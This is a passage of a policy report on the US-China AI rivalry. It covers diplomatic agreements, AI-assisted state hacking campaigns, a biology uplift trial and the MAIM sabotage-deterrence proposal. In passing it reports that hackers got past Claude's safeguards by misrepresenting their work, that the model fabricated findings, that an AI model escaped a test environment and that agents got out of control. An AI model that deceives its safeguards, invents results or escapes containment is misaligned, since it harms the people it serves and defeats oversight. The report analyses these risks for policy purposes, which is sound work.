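The next agreement came at the Washington summit in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials the weekend before. The White House then announced the channel and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. It didn't explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

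In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

AI was one item in a larger package. In the same speech, Bessent discussed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a new forum for investment disputes. He also mentioned China's promise to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans and 10 million tonnes of coal over two years, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

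Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media account, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the American broadcaster VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks includes the new agreement.

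Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would require or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins".

### Did the American lead make China cooperate?

Noahpinion claims that a comfortable American lead makes China more cooperative, on the premise that the Communist Party seeks power. If the claim is right, China should have agreed to more when it was further behind.

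| Date | How far behind China was | What the two governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Many Chinese companies relied on Meta's Llama models | Nothing concrete |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek had not yet released R1 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | Best open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
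| November 2026 | Probably about the same | By Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions; guardrails to follow |

Agreements became somewhat broader as Chinese models caught up, which is the opposite of what Noahpinion's claim implies, and the September deal followed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. This is weak evidence against the claim, because there are only four dates and much else changed between them, including the American president. A defender of the claim could also argue that Mythos frightened Beijing in April and that diplomacy took five months to follow. And a gap of four to seven months may not be the kind of comfortable lead that the claim is about.

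Trade explains the timing better. Trump and Xi had already met in Beijing in May, were trying to preserve a tariff truce, and needed something to announce at each summit. The Business Times reported in August that China wanted a warm atmosphere before Xi's visit and a "win-win" approach to the AI talks. An incident channel is an easy way to contribute to that. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that progress on farm trade was relatively easy compared with AI and chip controls.

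Fear of accidents explains the hotline and shared testing methods. Both would help if one country's AI agents got out of control, as OpenAI's did in July. Neither changes who is ahead, and two equally matched countries would have the same reasons to cooperate. China had the same worry about its own models. Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AI Security Institute test environment, though it didn't then attack other companies' websites. The day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator published a framework that treats loss of control as a core risk.

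The American position also changed more visibly than China's. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. By November he was announcing joint guardrails, after a series of domestic technology outages that led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The outages are a more likely cause of this change than the gap with China.

Xi's response to new chip restrictions is one point in Noahpinion's favour. The United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi went ahead with the meeting and still talked about cooperating on AI safety. A country that is behind and needs chips and trade may tolerate a lot. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan says he thinks Washington wants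 the two countries to manage the risks together while the United States keeps its advantage.

So far, though, China has accepted nothing that would slow its AI development. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. A proper test of the claim would need an offer that required China to give something up, such as by limiting the training of new models, and neither government is known to have made one. The United States also hasn't tried the generous half of Amodei's strategy on China, since it has offered neither access to Mythos nor a share of its benefits.

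### Did Chinese attacks increase?

If fear of Mythos had pushed China toward disruptive attacks, Chinese attacks should have increased after April. Martin said in mid-September that reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but that nobody had yet seen a proportionate rise in cyberattacks. So there is little sign of the effect in the first five months.

A large Chinese hacking campaign began in September. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, its name for a hacking group aligned with the Chinese government, for attacks on hundreds of organisations around the world. According to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026), the group used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for testing a network's defences. Most of the group's attempts failed, but in several cases it gained high-level access within three hours.

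One victim was ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Storm-0940, which has been active since 2021, used its access to ConnectWise to try to enter more than 2,250 customers' systems, making 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. The break-in caused disruption because ConnectWise took several cloud services offline while it investigated. But the group mainly aims to steal data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026).

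In early December American officials told The New York Times that China-linked hackers were probably behind recent breaches at the FBI, the CIA and the Agriculture Department. Experts in the report, which Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* summarises, said it was unusual for so many breaches to succeed at once and suggested that AI had made them easier. The attribution is less certain than Microsoft's, and China denies involvement. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the FBI had published an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, but that it didn't link the tool to these breaches or blame China for them. The CIA system was unclassified.

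Even if every attribution is right, the lead in frontier AI is a poor explanation for the campaign, which started five months after the Mythos announcement but soon after a Chinese engineer released ARTEX that summer. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, said that China's security services are often among the first to use a new tool when it offers a better way to break into systems. Other attackers were using AI too, which suggests that better tools explain the rise in attacks. Anthropic's September report described how Russia-linked hackers misused Claude, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels.

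Stealing documents from government agencies and defence companies is espionage, which China has carried out for decades, rather than the disruptive misuse that the attack prediction describes. None of the known intrusions damaged an American AI project. Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept building frontier models, so hacking hadn't replaced competition.

Bessent, by contrast, said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, a lead lowers *q*, the chance that an attack succeeds in the earlier misuse formula. Project Glasswing may have lowered it for some software. But ARTEX typically tries known flaws that organisations haven't fixed, and Storm-0940 also guessed passwords. A model that finds new flaws doesn't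 help an agency that hasn't installed the updates for known ones.

Punishment may deter attacks less than it used to. In *Dark models* (2026), Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. That would lower *s*, the chance of attribution, and make attacks more attractive whether or not China was behind in AI. Trump responded to the suspected breaches by saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us." A government that expects this reaction has little reason to fear retaliation for spying.

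Counts of known attacks also exclude undiscovered intrusions. In February 2024, American agencies said the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept hidden access to some American infrastructure for at least five years, apparently to cause disruption in a future conflict. This is the closest China is known to have come to preparing a cheap disruptive attack, and it began before ChatGPT existed. If Chinese hackers expanded that access after April because they feared Mythos, the evidence might not emerge until a crisis.

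## How cheap AI-assisted attacks have become

For fear of a leader to result in misuse, an attack must also be cheap, likely to work and hard to punish. In the earlier formula, *qB − k − sR*, that means a low *k*, a high *q* and a low *s*. Hackers have already used AI in real attacks, so the evidence on cyberattacks includes actual cases. No known biological attack has used AI, so the evidence there comes from a laboratory trial and one AI company's observations of its users.

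### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its coding tool, to break into organisations' networks. It attributed the attacks with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

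The hackers chose the targets. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude, which explored the victim's network, looked for weaknesses and sorted through what they found. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting what the work was for. They stepped in at a few decision points, such as before the break-in and the final theft of data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

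Claude also made things up. It reported finding login details that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work AI did, not how well the attack went. If "a handful" means four or five, the group breached about one target in seven, and nobody knows how many it would have breached without AI.

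Saving labour also affects the decision to attack less than it seems to. In the earlier worked example, an attack cost 1 and had a net value of −2 when the chance of attribution was 0.4. Cutting the cost by nine-tenths raises that value only to −1.1, so the laggard still refrains, because the cost was already small. AI does increase the number of attacks a team can run. If its members do only 10–20% of the work, they can handle five to ten times as many. This weakens the case for misuse as a substitute for competing, because that case depended on something like skilled hackers being too scarce for a state to do both.

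### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders can check very little of this. The 2025 report doesn't explain how Anthropic connected the group to the Chinese state, or give the technical traces that would let other companies search their own networks for the same intruders. AI CERTs notes that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. The security researcher Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else can. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open models.

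Anthropic has an interest in the story, since it argues in the same report that defenders need Claude too. But the report also embarrasses the company, and an advertisement would probably have left out the invented passwords. I treat the campaign as real, the blame as plausible, and the exact share of work done by the model as Anthropic's own estimate.

Anthropic's next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives outsiders more evidence to examine. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes technical traces for several of its cyber cases. Microsoft had also independently described part of one case in July. The National (2026) quotes a skeptical X user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without question, though the user offered no evidence that any of them were wrong.

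### Are hackers doing anything new?

Hackers linked to each of America's four main cyber adversaries use AI. The North Korean entry in the table comes from Security Affairs' *Google*, and the others come from Anthropic.

| Apparent link | What the hackers used AI for | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| China (GTG-1002) | Most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations | Intelligence |
| Russia (GTG-20006) | Running phishing campaigns, rebuilding malware, sorting stolen data | Intelligence, mainly on Ukraine and its drone suppliers |
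| Iran (three groups) | Profiling Israelis, tracking US Navy ships from public data, writing spyware | Intelligence, military targeting, surveillance of Iranians |
| North Korea (UNC2970) | Researching targets | Preparing cyber operations |

Most AI-assisted attacks are old activities done faster. Google reported in February 2026 that government-backed groups were using AI throughout their attacks, especially for reconnaissance and deceiving people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Google hadn't yet seen any of them achieve a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. In October 2025, OpenAI had similarly described hackers adding AI to old methods to save time.

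Anthropic agrees that the attacks are familiar but says their economics have changed. Without a government's resources, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A lone French-speaking activist, also without such resources, targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14.

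A few things do look new. In November, Google (2025) reported malware that uses AI to rewrite its own code while running to avoid detection. Anthropic says none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique, but the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw, and the students in Hunan found several such flaws.

Speed can also give attackers a new ability. Security companies used to slow spies down by learning to recognise their malware, which forced the spies to write more. The Russian group had AI agents watch for detection and rebuild its malware until security products no longer recognised it. The group's methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. If the rebuilding works reliably, detection barely slows the attacker. Anthropic qualifies this claim with "at least in theory" and doesn't report how often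 the rebuilt malware evaded detection.

Attackers' technical skill seems to matter less than it did. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out by how well they organised AI agents to work together. The study covers only people Anthropic caught misusing its own service.

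Only one misuse case in the September 2026 report, an attempt at distillation, involved Mythos-class models. The hackers used Anthropic's ordinary products. A state that is far behind in building AI can therefore still use the leader's models for cheap attacks.

### Spying is not disruption

Almost everything in the table is espionage, whereas the second prediction is about attacks that damage or coerce.

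*The End of the Gray Zone?*, a conference paper by Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), explains why success at cyber espionage doesn't imply success at military cyberattack. A spy needs to get in only once, at any time, while a military attacker needs a particular system to fail at a particular moment and has to be able to repeat it. The paper finds that cyberattacks have helped on the battlefield only when the attacker was far stronger than the victim, as when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 or when Caracas briefly lost power as American forces arrived. Russia's attacks on Ukraine's communications and energy networks in 2022 did limited damage, and Ukraine recovered quickly. These cases count against the idea that cyber disruption suits the side that is behind.

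Bahrami and colleagues nevertheless think AI is changing this, because most of the old limits came from human labour. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. In an invented example, if hackers disable five systems a day and engineers restore five, the damage never builds up. If AI lets the hackers disable eight a day, 90 systems will be down after a month. Withers (2025) makes a similar argument about preparation in *Tipping the Scales*. A sophisticated attack is hard to time to coincide with an invasion because it takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, and Withers argues that automation could remove that bottleneck.

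The argument is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that it holds in a war between well-matched opponents. Two of the paper's five contributors also work at Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking agents, and two at Cisco, which sells security products.

Anthropic's report describes little disruptive activity. One Iranian toolkit included a short command for wiping a disk. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control the current of home electric-car chargers, but they were after ransom money. Some state-linked cases came closer to planning physical harm, but as preparation for conventional war. Iranian users compiled targeting handbooks on American warships, and Iran was at war with the United States for part of that period. A researcher linked to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences built software for choosing which air defences to suppress first, with a default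 scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan.

Still, a spy who can copy a company's files can often delete them. AI-assisted spying could give a state many more footholds like Volt Typhoon's hidden access to American infrastructure, and the state could decide later how to use them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Unlike hacking, a biological attack involves final steps that a computer can't do. The same is true of attacks with other weapons. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and came back within hours to ask Claude why the test had failed.

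*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody received instructions or help from staff.

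The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did worse on the main measure by one person, which is too small a difference to mean anything. It did better at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Its members also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and they got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

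After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also have lowered success. The same model estimated an improvement of only 1.32 times for the whole sequence of three core tasks, so multiplying the per-task figure across those tasks would overstate the effect.

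Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells is easier than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI grew less confident that it was helping, and the group without it increasingly thought it would have helped.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. With so few completions, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. The participants mostly used AI without much skill; 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

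### What Anthropic saw in 2026

The models have improved a great deal since that summer. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that models such as Claude Opus 4, which the trial's participants used, were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says the evidence for its current models is "no longer certain", and it released Claude Fable 5 with stronger restrictions on biological questions as a precaution. Anthropic hasn't found that the newer models are dangerous, but it can no longer rule that out, and no equivalent of the 2025 trial has tested them.

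Anthropic also described five cases of scientists whose work could in principle support biological weapons. Three involved viruses and two involved toxins or venoms. Several of the scientists had links to state research programmes, and one project was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

Claude gave some researchers more help than others. A bird-flu researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest models, which provided mostly clerical help with analysis and planning. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The proposed work aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of use by institutions linked to hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them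 ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and laboratories, so outsiders can't judge how worrying the cases are. It says they don't show an imminent biological threat. The cases also show that scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude want it badly enough to reach it through intermediaries. A laggard whose researchers depend on the leader's models in this way could also lose access to them by provoking the leader.

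### Why a plague is a poor weapon for a laggard

The trial tested whether AI lets people do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. A government can already hire virologists and give them a laboratory, and the Soviet Union built its enormous biological programme without AI. What matters for a state is how much faster or better AI makes its experts, which a trial with undergraduates can't measure. The trial's results could even be a poor guide to this, since Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more out of AI because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong reply.

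Beginners matter more for the risk from terrorists. That risk is serious, but terrorist groups aren't competing in the AI race, so they wouldn't be reacting to a lead.

States have a different reason for caution. A contagious disease can't be aimed, and it may come back to the country that released it. The misuse formula then needs another term:

*qB − k − sR − tH*

where *t* is the chance that the disease spreads at home and *H* is the harm it does there. At an attribution chance of 0.2, misuse was worth +6. If an epidemic at home would cost 100, a 6% chance of one wipes out the whole gain. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 and still announced an outbreak of Covid-19 in May 2022, so even a very isolated country can't assume that *t* is low. A poor country with weak hospitals would also suffer a higher *H* than the rival it was attacking.

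An attacker could reduce the danger to itself by vaccinating its own people first. But vaccinating millions of people against an obscure disease just before an outbreak would strongly suggest that the attacker was responsible, and the virus might mutate enough that the vaccine no longer worked.

Toxins and diseases that don't spread between people avoid this problem, but they are far less destructive, and using them would be closer to a chemical attack.

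A state might threaten to release a pathogen without intending to do it. Such a threat is hard to make believable because the pathogen would devastate the state's own population. The exception is a government that expects to be destroyed anyway, which neither *H* nor *R* restrains much. The second prediction is most frightening in this case, because a rival's decisive strategic advantage is supposed to make a government expect destruction. But China, Russia and North Korea can already threaten terrible harm with nuclear weapons, which can be aimed and, unlike a pathogen, don't spread back to the attacker's own people.

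### Does AI make attackers harder to catch?

According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, investigators used to judge from an attack's sophistication whether a state or amateurs were behind it. Anthropic now considers that clue unreliable, because AI gives a single activist abilities that once required a team. AI also removes the bad grammar that used to give away foreign phishing emails. Some hackers run their attacks on stolen AI accounts, so the activity appears to come from an innocent customer.

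These changes could matter a lot in a close case. In the earlier example, misuse breaks even when the chance of attribution is 0.35. If that chance falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the value of misuse rises from −2 to +2, a much bigger effect than cutting the attack's cost by 90%.

But AI also gives investigators a new source of evidence. A hacker who works through Claude leaves Anthropic a record of every request. Anthropic learned from these records that one member of the Hunan group had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for a hacking job at another. It also found the Russian operator's online nickname. Attackers can avoid leaving such records by running an open-weight model on their own computers. The best open models are a few months behind the closed ones, which limits how much capability attackers give up by switching.

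Besides an attacker's skill, investigators can still look at the choice of victims, the servers the attacker reuses and the route that stolen money takes. Even after AI tools had spread, the FBI took only days to blame North Korea for the largest cryptocurrency thefts. AI has probably made it harder to tell a state from a criminal at first, but there is little evidence yet that it lets states escape blame for large attacks.

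Biological attacks may be harder to trace, with or without AI. Anthropic points out that if a virus already circulates, investigators would struggle to distinguish a deliberate release from a natural outbreak. That lowers *s* for the attacker, but it also makes the attack useless for coercion, since a victim that doesn't know it has been attacked won't make concessions.

### Can the leader's own AI protect it?

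Withers judges that until recently AI mostly helped defenders, because it let them monitor far more activity than people could and respond immediately. He thinks that could change, partly because attackers may automate whole operations. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable AI better than defenders can, since a failed attack does them little harm, while a defensive system that shuts down the wrong computer harms the people it protects.

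His other reason is the cost of running the best models. Suppose it costs $1,000 to have one examine a single system thoroughly. A company with 10,000 systems would pay $10 million to check them all, but an attacker needs to find only one weak system and could examine 20 for $20,000.

A lead, at least in computing power, helps if defence depends on running expensive models over everything, because the country with about 16 times its rival's AI computing power can do more of it. The leader can also give its defenders a new model before anyone else has it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends a more general version of this approach, which is to delay wide access to abilities that favour attackers while strengthening AI for defence.

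Withers was writing in September 2025, before Mythos, so he couldn't consider how a model so good at finding flaws would help each side. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine common arguments that cyber favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considers how AI would affect each. Lohn concluded that there is no single answer. For example, defenders know their own networks and can rearrange them, but attackers choose whom to strike and when.

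That last advantage limits how much a lead can protect a country from misuse. A spy who wants one company's designs has to get past that company's defences, but a laggard that only wants to cause harm can attack whoever is weakest. Lohn notes that small organisations can't afford large security teams, and that state, local and tribal governments manage much of America's critical infrastructure. The leader's best AI may greatly lower *q* for an attack on Microsoft but hardly change it for an attack on a small town's waterworks.

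## Proposals and war games about sabotaging the leader

A laggard that wants to stop the leader from winning has to damage the leader's AI project, however well defended it is. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of such damage to deter the leader. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Amodei and Aschenbrenner, by contrast, hope that the leader's advantage will make the laggard give up.

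### How MAIM would restrain the leader

The proposal starts from two fears about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The leader could use it to dominate rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project however competent or well-meaning they think the leader is.

The fear that AI will escape control is a problem for the deals that Amodei and Aschenbrenner want to offer. Even if Beijing believed an American promise not to interfere in its affairs, the promise wouldn't protect China from an AI that the Americans couldn't control. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats loss of control as highly likely if a state lets AI systems do AI research by themselves at full speed.

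The paper describes a ladder of responses, each more drastic than the last.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' messages, getting into their devices and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
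| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to assets unrelated to AI |

Stealing a model sits oddly on the second step, since a thief who runs the stolen model is catching up by copying.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. They say that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let a state spy on the projects at most AI companies. Training runs are also unpredictable, so developers may mistake sabotage for bad luck. A leader that understands this should expect its rivals to disable any bid for dominance before it succeeds, and so should not make one.

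A threat of sabotage can deter the leader only if the leader knows that its rival can get into its networks. But a state that proves it has access shows the other side what to fix, which makes the sabotage harder to carry out. The paper calls for each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, which is easier to achieve with missiles than with hacking.

MAIM also differs from the nuclear deterrence it imitates, Mutual Assured Destruction, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. MAIM relies instead on preventive sabotage, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out, so the rival must act before the leader has harmed it.

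An invented example shows how strong the threat has to be. Let a bid for dominance be worth *G* to the leader if it succeeds and cost *c* to mount. Let *m* be the chance that sabotage stops it and *D* the extra damage that the sabotage does. The bid is then worth

*(1 − m)G − c − mD*

If *G* is 100, *c* is 20 and sabotage does no extra damage, the leader should go ahead unless *m* is above 0.8. If sabotage also does damage worth 40, that threshold falls to about 0.57. Quietly spoiling a training run does little extra damage, so it deters the leader only if it almost always works. A missile attack would do far more damage, but a leader with nuclear weapons may doubt that anyone would launch one.

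### Who usually sabotages whom

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares covert sabotage of an AI project with Stuxnet and notes that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases a stronger state wanted to stop a weaker one from catching up. The same was true when Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 and when some American officers called for preventive war in the 1940s.

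MAIM depends on a laggard attacking a leader, and precedents for that are much harder to find. One likely reason is that the weaker side has more to fear from retaliation. The Soviet Union used its spies inside the Manhattan Project to copy the bomb rather than to sabotage the project. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres show that a weaker state can hit such targets, but Iran was already at war.

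The America First Policy Institute argues that China's weaknesses in AI have already pushed it into distilling, stealing and sabotaging American technology. The evidence for distillation is good, but distillation is copying rather than sabotage, and none of the known Chinese intrusions of 2026 damaged an American AI project.

### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks MAIM into three premises and gives each a probability in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He assumes that the United States is ahead of China.

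1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same numbers also show what happens the rest of the time.

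| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but causes no six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

By Delaney's numbers, for every three cases in which the United States backs down, there are two in which it suffers a damaging attack and does not back down. If those numbers are right, MAIM is a dangerous way to slow AI down.

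The result depends heavily on each guess. Lowering either the second or the third premise to 30% halves it to about 13%. Raising either of those to 90% brings it to 38%, and raising the first to 90% brings it to 32%. All three would have to be about 80% likely for the United States to have an even chance of backing down.

Delaney multiplies the premises' probabilities because he considers the premises "largely independent", but he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response. Multiplying is correct if the 60% for the third premise already assumes that China has attacked. If that figure instead describes the United States in general, the product could be too high or too low.

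An example shows how large the error can be. This example assumes the American government is equally likely to be cautious or hawkish. A cautious government backs down 90% of the time and a hawkish one 30%, for an average of 60%. If China can tell them apart and attacks the cautious one 90% of the time and the hawkish one 30%, the total rises to about 32%. If China instead attacks the hawkish government more often because it fears it more, and the two attack rates are reversed, the total falls to 19%.

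A bigger flaw is that the second premise requires China to actually attack. If the threat alone kept the United States from racing, that would be MAIM's greatest success, but the premise would be false because China wouldn't have attacked. Delaney recognises that the United States might not race, or at least not visibly, if it expected an attack. His 25% is best read as the chance of an attack followed by an American retreat. The chance that MAIM restrains the United States in some way is probably higher.

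The 70% for China's expectations is a forecast about future opinion. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than influential Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, and he expects China's awareness to grow as AI improves. When China's security minister listed the risks of AI in September 2026, he put political rumours first, which doesn't suggest that Beijing expected to lose its power to AI.

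### Sabotage or catching up?

China may decide that it doesn't need sabotage because it can follow quickly, perhaps by stealing American models. If it stays close, the United States never gains a decisive strategic advantage, so China has no need to attack to prevent one. The size of the lead matters because a rival that could plausibly catch up has less reason to risk an attack. Delaney cautions that a shortage of chips could leave China uncompetitive even if it had the same models.

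He suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia can't otherwise compete. This is one of the clearest arguments that a country might use sabotage as a substitute for competing in AI. But Russia has been far behind for years, and its known AI-assisted hacking has mostly been espionage related to Ukraine.

### Unclear limits and false alarms

MAIM soon attracted critics, including RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered the critics, and Delaney draws on both sides to set out the main objections and replies.

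AI progress lacks the clear line that nuclear deterrence has, where a strike either happens or doesn't. The United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Even the moment when AI starts to improve itself would be hard to identify.

The reply is that uncertainty can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets or drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, which probably makes it more careful. China could also show where its limits are by starting with small acts of sabotage and increasing the pressure. This is a fair reply, but pilots near NATO airspace can see from the border roughly where the danger begins, and AI training has no comparable boundary.

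The laggard also has to know how far the leader has got. AI Frontiers argues that computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest things to observe but can mislead, because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data matter too. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials even though they had been watching China's AI industry for years. A government might also mistake a rival's stockpile of chips for a dash to superintelligence when the chips were only for a national cloud service.

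False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. The intelligence service detects this 90% of the time, but it also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Real alarms then occur in 4.5% of years and false ones in 9.5%, so about two in three alarms are false. These numbers are invented, but the problem exists whenever the feared event is rare.

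Waiting for better information is also dangerous. If each side expects the other to strike once it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to strike first. AI Frontiers warns that this could spiral.

The time a laggard has to respond depends on how quickly AI improves itself. If the process takes hours or days, the laggard may notice too late. If it takes many years, others can keep up and there may be no decisive advantage to prevent. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works best between these extremes. Delaney thinks the process is likely to take months to years, which would give China time to respond.

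Poor visibility is less of an obstacle for China than for the United States. AI Frontiers describes security at American AI companies as lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government that can watch people freely. So the country that is behind may see its rival better, which helps MAIM in the case most relevant to this report, where the trailing country watches the leader.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using inspections to make rivals' AI work more visible. It suggests that an AI system could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival was keeping to its limits, without revealing secrets. No such system exists yet, so governments would have to rely on spies for now, and a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the technology as well.

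### Can the leader protect its data centres?

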